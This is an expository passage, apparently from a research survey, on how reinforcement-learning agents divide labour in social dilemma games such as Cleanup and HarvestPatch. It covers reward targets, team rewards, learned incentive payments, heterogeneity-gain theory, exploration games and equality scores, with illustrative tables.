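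The numbers in this example are illustrative. Each of five agents either cleans up waste or picks apples for a whole episode, and the pickers share the apples equally. It takes two cleaners to keep up with the waste, and a third or fourth mostly leaves fewer agents to pick. Each agent learns from a weighted sum of its own reward and the mean reward of the others, as in Madhushani and colleagues' work.

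| Cleaners | Apples picked | Apples per picker | Angle above which a picker would rather clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0° |
| 1 | 30 | 7.5 | 27.6° |
| 2 | 80 | 26.7 | 86.4° |
| 3 | 60 | 30 | none |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | none |
| 5 | 0 | – | – |

Suppose one agent is already cleaning. A picker gets 7.5 apples, and the other four agents average 5.6. If the picker starts cleaning too, it gets nothing and the others' average rises by about 14.4, to 20. The switch is worthwhile when tan θ is above 0.52 (θ above about 27.6°). With two agents already cleaning, a picker that switched would give up 26.7 apples to raise the others' average from 13.3 to 15, which is worthwhile only when tan θ is above 16 (θ above about 86.4°).

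These thresholds determine where each kind of group can settle, meaning that no agent would do better by switching jobs on its own.

| Group | Cleaners | Apples picked |
|---|---|---|
| Five at 0° | 0 or 1 | 0 or 30 |
| Five at 90° | 3, 4 or 5 | 60, 30 or 0 |
| Five at 45° | Any 2 | 80 |
| Two at 75°, three at 0° | The two at 75° | 80 |

The mixed group does better than a group of selfish agents, which cleans too little, or a group of altruists, which cleans too much, but no better than five agents at 45°. The mixed group's average target is 30°, and five agents at 30° could also reach 80 apples, because they too are between the two thresholds.

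The mixed group has only one stable division of jobs, while the 45° group has ten, one for each possible pair of cleaners. Each of the five agents in the 45° group wants two agents to clean but prefers not to be one of them. If each cleans independently with probability 0.4, there are two cleaners on average, but exactly two in only about a third of episodes. The mean harvest is then about 52 apples, and no other probability raises it above about 53. Identical agents need something to break the symmetry, such as a chance event early in training that makes one slightly better at cleaning.

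A mixture helps only if it contains roughly the right number of each kind of agent. One agent at 75° and four at 0° would have one cleaner and get 30 apples. Four altruists and one selfish agent would get 60 apples at best.

Random play does better in this example than in the real game, where random groups harvest almost nothing. In the example, five agents that each toss a coin would average 53 apples, more than selfish agents could get.

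The shape of the curve is realistic, though. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) describes the same rise and fall in a ten-agent version of Cleanup. Too few cleaners and too many can produce the same total reward, so you can't tell from the total alone which mistake a group is making.

 
Too few cleaners and too many can produce the same total reward, so the total alone doesn't reveal which mistake a group is making.

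### What agents with higher targets did

McKee and colleagues looked for this pattern in the behaviour of trained agents. For each game, they picked one successful mixed population with a mean target of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°, and recorded 100 episodes, each with five randomly chosen players. They then estimated how an agent's behaviour changed with its target.

The table gives their estimates and the difference they imply between agents at 67.5° and 82.5°, one standard deviation either side of the mean. The difference is calculated on the assumption that the estimates are per degree.

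| Game | Behaviour | Estimate (β) | Difference over 15° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Pollution cleaned per episode | 1.68 | 25 |
| Cleanup | Apples in view when the agent leaves for the river | 0.028 | 0.4 |
| HarvestPatch | Abstention score | 0.0065 | 0.1 |

All three relationships were statistically significant. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets cleaned more and went to clean earlier, while there were still apples to pick. The second effect is small, less than half an apple, but it fits the idea that these agents clean to prevent a shortage instead of reacting to one.

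The abstention score measures how consistently an agent avoids eating the last apple in a patch. It is 1 if the agent never eats one, and it falls as the agent eats more of them or eats them earlier. Agents with higher targets scored higher. They also kept further away from other players, which makes it less likely that several agents will strip the same patch. The agents are dividing territory more than jobs, since all of them still harvest.

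McKee and colleagues also compared each agent's target angle with the angle it observed. In Cleanup, each 1° difference in target went with a 2.08° difference in observed angle, so agents with targets 15° apart observed angles about 31° apart. In HarvestPatch, the ratio was 1.51. Small differences in target therefore went with larger differences in what agents earned relative to the others, as one would expect if the targets led them towards different jobs.

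The five-agent example suggests how such small differences could matter. Nearly all the targets in these populations lie between 27.6° and 86.4°, where an agent would become the second cleaner but not the third, so the thresholds alone don't determine who cleans. But an agent at 80° gains 12.9 in target reward by becoming the second cleaner, while an agent at 60° gains 8.7. The agent at 80° would therefore probably learn to clean first, after which the other does better by picking. This is only a conjecture about McKee and colleagues' agents, which learned from the angle penalty instead of the weighted sum.

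The behavioural evidence comes from one population per game, chosen because it did well, and relates each agent's behaviour only to its own target. If targets determine which agents clean, an agent at 75° should clean more when the other four are at 65° than when they are at 85°, but the published estimates don't test this.

### Sharing rewards within a team

Agents with the same reward formula can also divide the work. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, split six Cleanup agents into teams of equal size and had each agent learn from its team's average reward. They trained each arrangement eight times. The table shows the most common division of labour.

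| Each agent learns from | Cleaners | Pickers | Group's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward | 1 | 5 | Lowest |
| The average of a team of two | 2 | 4 | Highest |
| The average of a team of three | 2 | 4 | Highest |
| The average of all six | 4 | 2 | In between |

Much as in the five-agent example, there is too little cleaning at one end and too much at the other, but the excess cleaning has a different cause. Altruists at 90° have an incentive to over-clean because they get no reward from their own apples. Agents that learn from the average reward of all six do benefit when a surplus cleaner starts picking, so their over-cleaning is a failure of learning.

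*The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, by the same researchers, examined this failure more closely. Every agent in a run used the same weights. When 0.2 of the weight moved from the whole group's reward to each agent's own, the number of pickers rose from two to four, as described earlier. In typical runs, the two pickers collected over 700 apples each and the four pickers about 600 each.

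The average reward rose by 33%, from 230.3 to 305.5. In the typical runs, the total apple count rose by about 70%, from about 1,400 to 2,400, so the division of labour was probably less clear in some of the other runs.

With the new weights, each apple an agent picks counts for 0.2 + 0.8/6, or 0.33, in its own reward, and each apple another agent picks counts for 0.13. The ratio of the second value to the first is 0.4, close to the ratio of 0.5 at which groups in Clean Up earned the most in SocialJax. Those groups earned much less with a common reward. Both results suggest that a larger stake in its own apples helps a surplus cleaner discover picking.

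Team rewards worked for a similar reason. When agents put 80% of the weight on the reward of their two-agent team and 20% on their own, two of the three teams each learned to split into one cleaner and one picker. Both agents in the third team picked and relied on the other teams to clean. The average reward was 299.4. When the team's weight fell to 60%, only one team split fully into a cleaner and a picker, and the average reward fell to 249.8.

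### Agents that pay each other

A selfish agent may clean if the pickers give it more than it would get by picking. In the five-agent example, each of the two cleaners could get 7.5 apples by going back to picking. The three selfish pickers could exceed that by giving up slightly more than 5 apples each. Each picker would keep about 21.7, nearly three times what it would get with only one cleaner.

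Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, built agents that learn to make such payments. Each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate "incentive function", a neural network that looks at what the other agents are doing and sets a reward for each of them. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode and pay one another according to their current incentive functions.
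2. Each agent updates its policy to increase its reward from the environment plus the payments it receives.
3. The agents play another episode with their updated policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function so that the effect on the others' learning raises its own reward from the environment, minus a cost for paying.

The second episode matters because a payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it. An ordinary learner that treats paying as just another action experiences the loss immediately and may never connect it with the later benefit.

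In a two-agent version of Cleanup on small maps, one agent specialised in cleaning while the other collected almost all the apples and paid the cleaner. Their collective return approached that of a pair trained centrally to maximise their joint reward. Ordinary learners that could pay each other also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples.

Yang and colleagues also tested how the picker rewarded scripted partners. At several points in training, it gave more reward to an agent that removed waste than to one that fired its cleaning beam and missed. Later it rewarded misses too, probably because its real partner no longer missed and the picker had forgotten the difference.

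These agents all start with the same design and the same selfish objective. The payments then give them different rewards to learn from, so the difference in incentives arises during training instead of being set in advance. (Other methods have agents learn their SVO targets.)

In Cleanup, however, payments did not reduce the payer's own reward, and the training objective counted them at only one ten-thousandth of their value. In the lever-and-door game Escape Room, payments counted at full value when agents learned what to pay, and groups of two and three agents still came close to the highest possible returns of 9 and 8, respectively.

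### Separate policies and identity numbers

Identical agents also need a way to behave differently once their jobs differ. Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, trained seven small language models to play Clean Up, rewarding each agent for the group's total apples. At each decision, a model chose from options such as eating a particular apple or cleaning a particular patch of waste.

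In one version, each of the seven agents had its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model, while in the other they all shared one. The agents with private adapters split into cleaners and eaters and collected 93.25 apples per episode, compared with 0.10 in the shared version. The shared version occasionally reached about 55 apples during training and then fell back. Mao and Perrault argue that this happens because the updates for cleaning and eating pull the same weights in opposite directions. With private adapters, random starting weights and random choices during play create small differences between agents, which training can then enlarge.

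Mao and Perrault trained the shared version only once, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In SocialJax, by contrast, agents did about equally well whether or not they shared a network, so separate weights may matter more for some models and training methods than for others.

Another solution is to give each agent a number. In Gallego's *Beyond Scalar Rewards* experiments, a language model writes one program that controls all ten agents in Cleanup and can read each agent's number. One such program has agents 0, 5, 1 and 6 start cleaning when waste covers more than 15%, 20%, 40% and 45% of the river, respectively. The other six never clean. The agents' numbers let the program give them different thresholds for starting to clean, as different targets do in the five-agent example.

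Changing how many agents do each job may work better than fixed assignments. When the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro received measures such as equality and sustainability in addition to the average reward, it wrote programs that sent more agents to clean as pollution rose. The total reward per step was 2.75, compared with 1.79 when the model received only the average reward. Better positioning for the cleaning beam also contributed to the gain.

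Agents can also rotate jobs. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) had an AI agent redesign the prompts, feedback and helper code for the program-writing model. When the AI agent aimed for the highest total reward, it favoured permanent cleaners. When it aimed to help the worst-off agent, it had the agents take turns. With Gemini, the group earned 3.20 per step under the first aim and 3.16 under the second, with much more equal rewards under the second. Taking turns is harder to coordinate, though, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same change of aim reduced the total from 3.12 to 2.57.

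A central program controls every agent here, and no agent can refuse its assigned work. The experiments therefore show how much reward a good schedule can produce, not what self-interested learners would settle on. The altruists' problem also occurred in one run that optimised only the prompt, where every agent cleaned and none ate. The group's equality score was a perfect 1, but its total reward was negative because each use of the cleaning beam subtracted 1.

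*Avalon-M1* breaks the symmetry between agents by having one shared policy hire copies of itself and assign each a role. During training on software tasks, the share of copies hired to build fell by 25.8 percentage points, while the shares hired to lead and to check work rose by 11.5 and 13.5 points. On separate software benchmarks, the shares shifted in the same directions but by less than half as much. These tasks are cooperative, so the results show that a policy can learn to divide work from a shared reward, but not that agents in a social dilemma would accept a job that lowers their own reward.

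### Division of labour or free-riding

When fewer agents clean, the group may have divided the work, or the others may be free-riding. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues distinguish the two by measuring the total waste the group clears. If a few agents keep the total high and returns don't fall, they have probably specialized in cleaning, but if the total and returns both fall, the others are probably free-riding.

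By this test, groups of Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemma 4 31B agents seemed to specialise over repeated trials. Groups of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned noticeably less in later trials and earned less, which looks more like free-riding.

A high return doesn't prove that agents have divided the work, either. Mao and Perrault also trained pairs of agents to cook in a kitchen where each could make soup alone. The pairs learned to deliver plenty of soup, but one agent did all the work while the other stood idle. Deliveries reliably meant that both agents were contributing only in a kitchen where neither could finish a soup alone.

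Agents can divide labour and still get a poor collective return. When Wei and colleagues trained pairs of selfish agents in a hard version of Cleanup, most pairs split into one agent that did most of the cleaning and another that ate nearly all the apples. The selfish pairs still collected significantly less than pairs trained to value both altruism and fairness. Complete specialisation is worthwhile only if concentrating each agent's effort on one task raises the return enough.

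### Specialists or generalists

McKee and colleagues regard fixed specialisation as a failure. In their populations of identical altruists, most agents did the communal work while a few took most of the apples, contrary to their own targets. Specialised agents like these keep the same job however much their group changes. McKee and colleagues say that mixed populations learn more general policies. Radke and colleagues reject the negative view of specialisation, pointing out that people often build teams by looking for someone to fill each role.

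The disagreement may come largely from how the experiments form groups. Radke and colleagues' six agents always play together, so two permanent cleaners are always present. McKee and colleagues draw five players from a population of 30. Suppose 12 of the 30 always clean and 18 always pick, which is the ideal proportion in the five-agent example. A random group of five has exactly two cleaners only 38% of the time, and the average harvest is about 54 apples, barely more than the 52 from agents that each clean with probability 0.4. Agents that could adjust to their group would harvest 80 every time.

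A narrow mixture around 75° could, in principle, provide that flexibility. In almost any group of five agents from such a population, exactly two cleaners would best suit the agents' targets, and the differences between those targets could help determine which two agents clean. The agents would have to detect from one another's behaviour when a cleaner was missing.

McKee and colleagues inferred that the policies were general from the higher median return, rather than observing it directly. The median could also have risen because more agents in the population had learned to pick apples well. A more direct test would place the same trained agent first with four pickers and then with four cleaners. A generalist would clean in the first group and pick in the second, while a specialist would do the same job in both.

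## When dividing the work raises the group's return

In some games, a group gets a higher return when its agents take different jobs, while in others it does just as well when they all do the same thing. In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) developed a test that distinguishes these games by the shape of the reward function. The test is about how agents behave, whatever their target rewards. It can show that a group needs its agents to behave differently, but they might do so even with a single shared target.

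### Effort, task scores and team reward

In the theory, each agent has one unit of effort to divide among several tasks. An inner function turns the efforts on each task into a score, and an outer function combines the scores into one reward for the whole team. Swapping two agents or two tasks doesn't change the reward, and extra effort never lowers it.

Suppose the inner function is the maximum, so a task's score is the largest effort any one agent puts into it. Each task then needs one full-time worker, and part-time helpers add nothing. Suppose the outer function is the minimum, so the team's reward is its lowest task score and the team can't neglect any task. The table shows what two agents can earn from two tasks.

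| How the agents divide their effort | Task scores | Team reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both work only on task 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| Both put 0.7 into task 1 and 0.3 into task 2 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Both split their effort equally | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One works only on task 1, the other only on task 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 |

With two tasks, agents that act alike can earn at most 0.5, because putting more effort into one task leaves less for the other. They earn 1 if they divide the tasks between them. The heterogeneity gain is the best reward a team can earn when its members may act differently, minus the best it can earn when they must all act alike. Here it is 0.5, and with M tasks and at least M agents it is (M − 1)/M.

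The gain from dividing the work disappears if a task's score is the agents' average effort instead of their maximum effort. Each task then scores 0.5 whether the two agents take one task each or both split their effort equally between the tasks.

Sometimes effort is all or nothing, for example because an agent can only be in one place at a time. Agents that act alike must then all choose the same task, so the other task scores 0. The gain rises from 0.5 to 1 when the inner function is the maximum, and from 0 to 0.5 when it is the average.

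### When acting differently pays

The general test compares more and less even ways of distributing the same total effort. One list of numbers majorizes another if both have the same total and, for every k, the k largest entries of the first add up to at least as much as the k largest entries of the second. For example, (1, 0.5, 0) majorizes (0.75, 0.5, 0.25), because 1 is more than 0.75, 1.5 is more than 1.25, and both lists add up to 1.5. Moving 0.25 from the largest entry of the first list to its smallest turns it into the second. Some pairs can't be ranked this way, such as (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1).

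A function is Schur-convex if its value never falls when a list becomes more unequal in this sense, and Schur-concave if its value never rises. Either property is strict if the value always changes. The sum of squares is strictly Schur-convex; for example, (1, 0) gives 1 and (0.5, 0.5) gives 0.5. The sum of square roots is strictly Schur-concave, and the same lists give 1 and about 1.41. A plain sum is both, because it doesn't depend on how the effort is distributed.

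Amir and colleagues prove three main results for teams with at least two agents and two tasks, where agents can divide their effort freely.

Theorem 3.1 applies when every inner function is strictly Schur-convex, meaning that a task scores more when the same total effort is divided less evenly among the agents, and when the team's reward rises whenever any task score does. The heterogeneity gain is then positive unless every optimal arrangement for agents that act alike has them all working full-time on the same task.

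The proof holds the total effort on each task fixed and concentrates it in as few agents as possible. Suppose three agents each split one unit of effort equally between two tasks, and a task's score is the sum of the squared efforts. Each task scores 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. If one agent instead works only on the first task and another only on the second, while the third still splits its effort, each task still gets 1.5 units of effort, but its score rises to 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

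The exception matters when the team benefits from neglecting a task. If the outer function also squares the task scores and adds them, two agents earn 2² = 4 by working on the same task, but 1 + 1 = 2 by taking one task each.

By Theorem 3.2, the heterogeneity gain is zero if every inner function is Schur-concave, meaning that spreading the same total effort more evenly never lowers the score. Agents that act alike can then match any specialised team, because dividing the team's total effort on each task equally among the agents lowers no score.

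This also applies when agents' efforts add up. In the Colonel Blotto game, commanders divide their troops among several battlefields. If allied troops fight equally well whoever sent them, the allied commanders gain nothing by using different plans. But if troops from different commanders work together badly, it helps to concentrate each commander's troops.

**Theorem 3.3** covers teams that benefit from concentrating on one task. It assumes that task scores are never negative, a task with no effort scores zero, and the scores always add up to the same total. If the outer function is strictly Schur-convex, the gain is again zero, because the reward is highest when one task has the whole total, and agents that act alike can achieve this by all choosing that task.

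With three or more tasks, the fixed-total condition can hold only if each score is proportional to the total effort on that task. Theorem 3.2 already rules out a gain in that case, so Theorem 3.3 adds something only when there are two tasks.

Roughly speaking, acting differently helps when effort has increasing returns within a task but the team can't make up for neglecting one task by doing another very well. The earlier example with the maximum and the minimum is an extreme case that falls just outside Theorem 3.1. Neither function meets the theorem's strict conditions, so Amir and colleagues calculated the gain for such cases directly.

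### Tests with trained agents

To test the theory, Amir and colleagues trained teams in which each agent had its own neural network and teams in which all agents shared one. The measured gain is the first team's return minus the second's. All members of a team received the same reward. The experiments used four settings:

- **Matrix game.** Four agents divide their effort among four tasks once, without observing anything.
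- **Multi-goal-capture.** Two agents move around a plane with two goals, and an agent's effort on a goal depends on how close it is to that goal compared with the other one.
- **2v2 Tag.** Two agents chase two scripted runners around obstacles. A chaser's effort on a runner is 1 once it has caught that runner and 0 before.
- **Football.** Two agents have to deal with the ball and an opponent. The reward from the theory is added to an ordinary football reward.

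The table shows the average gains for seven combinations of functions. Reward scales differ between settings, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Inner function | Outer function | Matrix game, predicted | Matrix game, measured | Multi-goal-capture | 2v2 Tag | Football |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Minimum | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 3.47 | 1.76 |
| Maximum | Average | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 1.18 |
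| Average | Minimum | 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.68 | – |
| Average | Average | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Minimum | Minimum | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Maximum | Maximum | 0 | 0.03 | 0.00 | −0.30 | – |
| Minimum | Maximum | 0 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.02 | – |

The gains are clearest where the theory predicts them. In tag, the gain is large with both the average and the minimum because catching a runner is all or nothing. In another version of the matrix game, where each agent had to choose a single task, the measured gains matched the predictions exactly.

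In Tag, the gain of 0.36 with the maximum and the average could easily be chance, because its standard deviation across nine training runs was 1.44. The gain with the maximum and the minimum was much more consistent, and it was still positive when eight agents chased three runners.

In theory the gain can't be negative, because agents that are free to act differently can also choose to act alike. The negative results come from learning. When the inner function is the minimum and the outer one is the maximum, the team scores highest if every agent works on the same task, but agents with separate networks took longer to converge on one. With eight agents and eight tasks, the measured gain here was −0.75.

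### Searching for rewards that favour differences

Amir and colleagues also built a search method, Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search (HetGPS), to find such rewards automatically. It trains a team with separate networks and a team with a shared network in the same environment. As they learn, it adjusts the environment's settings to widen the gap between their returns. Because the simulator is differentiable, the method can calculate exactly how a small change in a setting would affect each return.

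In Multi-goal-capture, the method's inner and outer functions each had an adjustable setting, t. Each function was a weighted average in which an entry x had a weight proportional to e^(tx). This is the ordinary average when t is 0, and it approaches the maximum as t rises and the minimum as t falls. For two agents and two tasks, the theory guarantees a gain of at least 0.45 when t is 3 for the inner function and 0 or less for the outer.

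When HetGPS started from the ordinary average for both functions, it raised t for the inner function and lowered it for the outer, as the theory predicts. It did the same when it started from the opposite of the predicted arrangement, with an inner t of −5 and an outer t of 5. After 100 million training steps, these had reached about 23 and −17. A second family of functions, based on powers instead of exponentials, gave the same result.

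This supports the theory, though the search adjusted only two numbers, and Amir and colleagues had also tested the extreme functions by hand in the same environment. HetGPS could be more useful for settings that the theory doesn't cover, such as the layout of a map.

### One network, different behaviour

Agents that share a network can also act differently if they observe enough. In Multi-goal-capture with the maximum and the minimum, agents with a shared network at first headed for the midpoint between the two goals, the best they can do while acting alike. Amir and colleagues then gave them a sensor that detected nearby agents. As its range increased, the gain from separate networks shrank, because agents with a shared network could see where their partner was and go to the other goal.

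Agents with the same policy could therefore divide the work once each could observe which job was free. This may be one reason separate networks made little difference in SocialJax, where agents can see part of the map around them. Programs that read an agent's identity number divide the work more directly.

### Room for two at the same task

Another way to predict specialisation is to ask whether agents would get in each other's way if they all did the whole job. *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares specialists, who do different parts of a task, with generalists, who each do all of it. Generalists work well when there is room for several agents at every step. Where there is only one workstation or a narrow passage, generalists have to queue, and dividing the steps between agents works better.

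The measure is based on Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for how much faster a job gets when more processors share it:

speed-up = 1 / sum over steps of (share of time the step takes / speed-up of that step)

Suppose a cook making soup spends 40% of the time on a step that needs the kitchen's only pot. A second cook can't speed up that step but doubles the speed of the rest, so the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.4/1 + 0.6/2), or about 1.43. With a second pot, each cook could make soup independently, and the speed-up would be 2.

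Mieczkowski and colleagues trained pairs of agents in 3,200 versions of Overcooked, a cooking game in which both agents receive the same reward. They measured specialisation by how much the two agents' mixes of actions differed. The agents specialised less when the predicted speed-up was higher (r = −0.486). The correlation was stronger (r = −0.667) in a smaller experiment where all the kitchens were the same size. In that experiment, a model based on the predicted speed-up correctly classified 90.9% of test cases as specialist or generalist.

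Agents also specialised more in larger kitchens, even where generalists should have been faster. Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest that specialising is easier to learn when there is more to explore, because each agent has to learn only part of the task. A stable division of labour therefore does not prove that dividing the work raises the group's return.

The same law limits teams of language models. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of one to five agents sets of 20 programming subtasks. The law caps the speed-up from five agents at about 3.6 times if 90% of the work can run in parallel, and at about 1.2 times if only 20% can. The teams gained most on the highly parallel sets and almost nothing on the highly serial ones. The subtasks were assigned in advance, so the experiment measured how much time a team saves but didn't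 test whether agents would choose to specialise.

### What this suggests about Cleanup and HarvestPatch

Amir and colleagues did not study Cleanup or HarvestPatch, so applying their theory to these games is an inference.

In Cleanup, a group can't eat more apples than grow or more than its members pick, which resembles taking the minimum of a cleaning score and a picking score. The work of different cleaners roughly adds up, as when the inner function is an average. At any moment an agent is either at the river or in the orchard, so its effort is all or nothing. The theory predicts a gain from dividing the work under these conditions, because a group whose members always act alike leaves one of the jobs undone.

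The waste builds up gradually, so a group could in principle clean together for a while and then pick together. It would probably collect fewer apples than if it divided the work. The river would get dirtier while everyone was picking, and ripe apples would take up space in the orchard while everyone was cleaning.

The theory gives much less support to having permanent cleaners. Agents can divide their time over an episode, so five agents that each clean for two-fifths of it do as much cleaning as two full-time cleaners. If they stagger their shifts, two agents are always at the river. The main drawback is the time spent walking to and from the river. If each agent lost a tenth of its time this way, the group would lose half an agent's work.

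Rotation reduced the group's return very little in Gallego's experiments with Gemini, where one program scheduled every agent's shifts. Agents that learn separately would have to coordinate their shifts themselves.

The speed-up formula would predict generalists, because several agents can work at the river or in the orchard at once. But it assumes that switching between steps takes no time, and the case for specialists gets stronger as the walk between the river and the orchard gets longer.

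HarvestPatch mostly requires the same restraint from every agent, so a patch's score depends on the least restrained agent that reaches it. This resembles taking the minimum as the inner function, a case where the theory predicts no gain. Agents might still benefit from dividing the map, because a patch that only one agent visits requires restraint from only that agent. McKee and colleagues' agents with higher targets did keep further away from others.

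Gallego draws a similar contrast between Cleanup, where the cleaners give up reward and everyone benefits, and Gathering, where every agent faces the same temptation to attack its rivals and take the apples. In Gathering, programs written only to maximize total reward also gave the agents almost equal rewards. In Cleanup, the corresponding programs written by Gemini had an equality score of only 0.55. Gathering's apples grow back on a fixed timer, so it is only a rough guide to HarvestPatch.

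These predictions fit McKee and colleagues' results, in which mixed populations earned the most in Cleanup and identical altruists earned the most in HarvestPatch. But the results don't show that the mixture of targets caused the higher return in Cleanup. The theory implies that agents in Cleanup need to behave differently from one another, and in the earlier example with one river, five agents with the same 45° target could do that.

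### What the theory leaves out

The theory also assumes a common reward, so no agent has an incentive to avoid cleaning. In a social dilemma, cleaning can lower an agent's own reward, so the theory can show that the group would benefit from having cleaners, but not that any agent would choose to clean.

Amir and colleagues also leave open how a game's dynamics affect the gain. The team's reward at each step depends on the agents' efforts at that step, whereas the apples in Cleanup depend on how much cleaning the group has already done. They note that the way a game changes from one state to the next could favour different behaviour across agents even when the reward function doesn't.

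In biology, *Topological constraints in early multicellularity favor reproductive division of labor* (2020) found that cells with few connections to others in their group can evolve complete specialisation even when concentrating on one function brings diminishing returns. Biologists have usually assumed that specialisation requires increasing returns, which the paper found to be true when every cell in a group interacts equally with every other. *The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups* (2021) similarly treats increasing returns as only one of three reasons for dividing labour.

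### One stays, one explores

Two selfish learners can fail to divide the work even when both would benefit from doing so. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) places two identical agents at one end of a line of sites. That end gives a reward of 1 per step, the far end gives a larger reward that neither agent knows about, and the sites in between give nothing. If both agents are at the same end, they split its reward.

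Each agent has a fixed exploration rate, the probability that it moves at random instead of heading for the best reward it has found. An agent with a rate of 0 never leaves the near end. An agent with a high rate is more likely to find the far end but also keeps wandering away from it.

The table shows the pair's total when the far end is four steps away and gives 2.1 per step. Rewards are discounted, with a time horizon of about 5,000 steps.

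| Behaviour | Exploration rates | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay | 0 and 0 | 5,000 |
| Both explore | 0.28 and 0.28 | 9,357 |
| One stays, one explores | 0 and 0.30 | 11,082 |

When one agent stays near the start, the pair always collects the near reward, worth 5,000 in total, and the explorer adds 6,082 from the far end. When both explore, they spend time travelling, often leave the near reward uncollected, and share the far reward when they meet there.

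Even so, Wolfe and Plotkin found that both agents usually ended up exploring when each repeatedly made small changes to its exploration rate that increased its own reward. This happened from 83% of starting points, and these pairs earned only 84% of the reward from the best outcome. Neither agent could do better by changing only its own rate, but both would have earned more if one had stayed while the other explored at a slightly higher rate.

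Dividing the work isn't always best in this game. If the far reward is large enough, the total is highest when both agents explore, because the second explorer adds more than the pair loses by leaving the near end empty.

A simple signal can help the agents divide the work. In a second version, an agent learns when its partner has reached the far end and can then switch to a different exploration rate. In the only Nash equilibrium for the rewards in the table, both agents explored at a rate of 0.36 until one found the far reward, and the other then stopped exploring. The total rose to 11,362, higher than any pair of fixed rates could achieve. As with the range sensor in Multi-goal-capture, two agents with the same strategy took different jobs because they had different information.

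Across three time horizons, Wolfe and Plotkin looked at cases where both agents explored although a division of labour would have raised their total return. The signal solved 45% to 100% of the cases in which both agents would have earned more by dividing the work, but only 8% to 29% of the rest. It can't help when neither agent explores enough to find the far reward.

Without the signal, most of the dilemmas in which neither agent could gain by changing its rate alone were conflicts of interest, because the better outcome would have left one agent worse off. A selfish agent has no reason to accept that loss, but an agent with a different target might. If the total rises when one agent stops exploring, its partner must gain more than that agent loses. In a pair, a 45° target under the weighted sum would therefore be enough to make stopping worthwhile, and both agents could have that target.

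## Unequal rewards and unfamiliar partners

Dividing the work can raise a group's collective return while leaving the agents that do the unrewarded part with almost nothing. It can also make each agent depend on partners that play a particular role. Collective return does not measure either problem. In HarvestPatch in the 2020 experiment, populations of identical altruists had the highest collective return but were also the least equal.

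### Equality scores

The table gives the average equality scores that McKee and colleagues found at the end of training.

| Population | Mean target | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | 0° | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Homogeneous | 45° | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Homogeneous | 90° | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Heterogeneous | 15° | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Heterogeneous | 30° | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Heterogeneous | 45° | 0.95 | 0.38 |
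| Heterogeneous | 60° | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Heterogeneous | 75° | 0.76 | 0.87 |

A population would score 0.29 if 29% of its agents shared all the reward equally and the rest got nothing. With 30 identical altruists, the score of 0.29 in HarvestPatch would mean that about 9 agents received reward, and the score of 0.41 in Cleanup would mean that about 12 did. The real distributions were surely less clear-cut.

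Mixed populations were not always more equal. In HarvestPatch, selfish populations and those at 45° scored higher on equality than the mixed 75° populations, but they earned only about half as much, so their agents had similarly low rewards. Most of the low equality scores in Cleanup mean little, because those populations earned almost nothing, so a few apples or fines could change the score a lot.

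Multiplying the collective return by the equality score is one simple way to account for both measures. In HarvestPatch, this gives about 890 for the mixed 75° populations, 650 for identical agents at 45° and 450 for identical altruists. In Cleanup, it gives about 1,690 for the mixed 75° populations and 230 for identical altruists. The mixed 75° populations come first in both games, although they did not have the highest collective return in HarvestPatch. As with the returns, the average target could explain this, because no population of identical agents had a target of 60° or 75°.

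### Why givers need a receiver

An agent with a 90° target avoids the angle penalty only if it earns nothing while the others earn something. Five such agents can't all avoid it, because at least one must earn the reward. If they share the reward equally, each has an angle of 45° and misses its target by 45°. If one agent takes everything, it misses by 90° and the other four meet their targets, so the average miss falls to 18°. With two equal receivers, the average is about 30°. The group therefore gets closer to its targets when fewer agents receive the reward.

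The roles also tend to reinforce themselves, because the same apple is worth more to the agent that already has the most reward. Suppose the receiver has a reward record of 10 and the four givers have records of zero. The receiver already observes the lowest possible angle, 0°, so another apple gives it +1 and no extra penalty. If a giver eats the apple instead, its observed angle drops from 90° to about 68°, and it starts to incur a penalty.

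McKee and colleagues describe the receivers as taking on the "burden" of being selfish. This arrangement also depends on which agents play together. If 9 of the 30 agents in a HarvestPatch population were receivers, about one in seven random groups of five would have no receiver.

### Whether altruists lose out in a mixed group

The more altruistic members of a mixed group probably earn less than their neighbours. In the two populations McKee and colleagues examined, agents with higher targets earned less relative to the others. The study doesn't report returns by target, but the equality scores give a rough idea of how large the gap could be.

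Suppose a population splits into a richer half and a poorer half, with equal rewards within each half. An equality score of 0.87 means that the poorer half earns 26% less than the average and the richer half 26% more. If the more altruistic agents in Cleanup were the poorer half, they would earn about 40% less than the others. But they would still earn 2.5 times as much as the average agent in a population of identical altruists, because the mixed populations produced much more reward.

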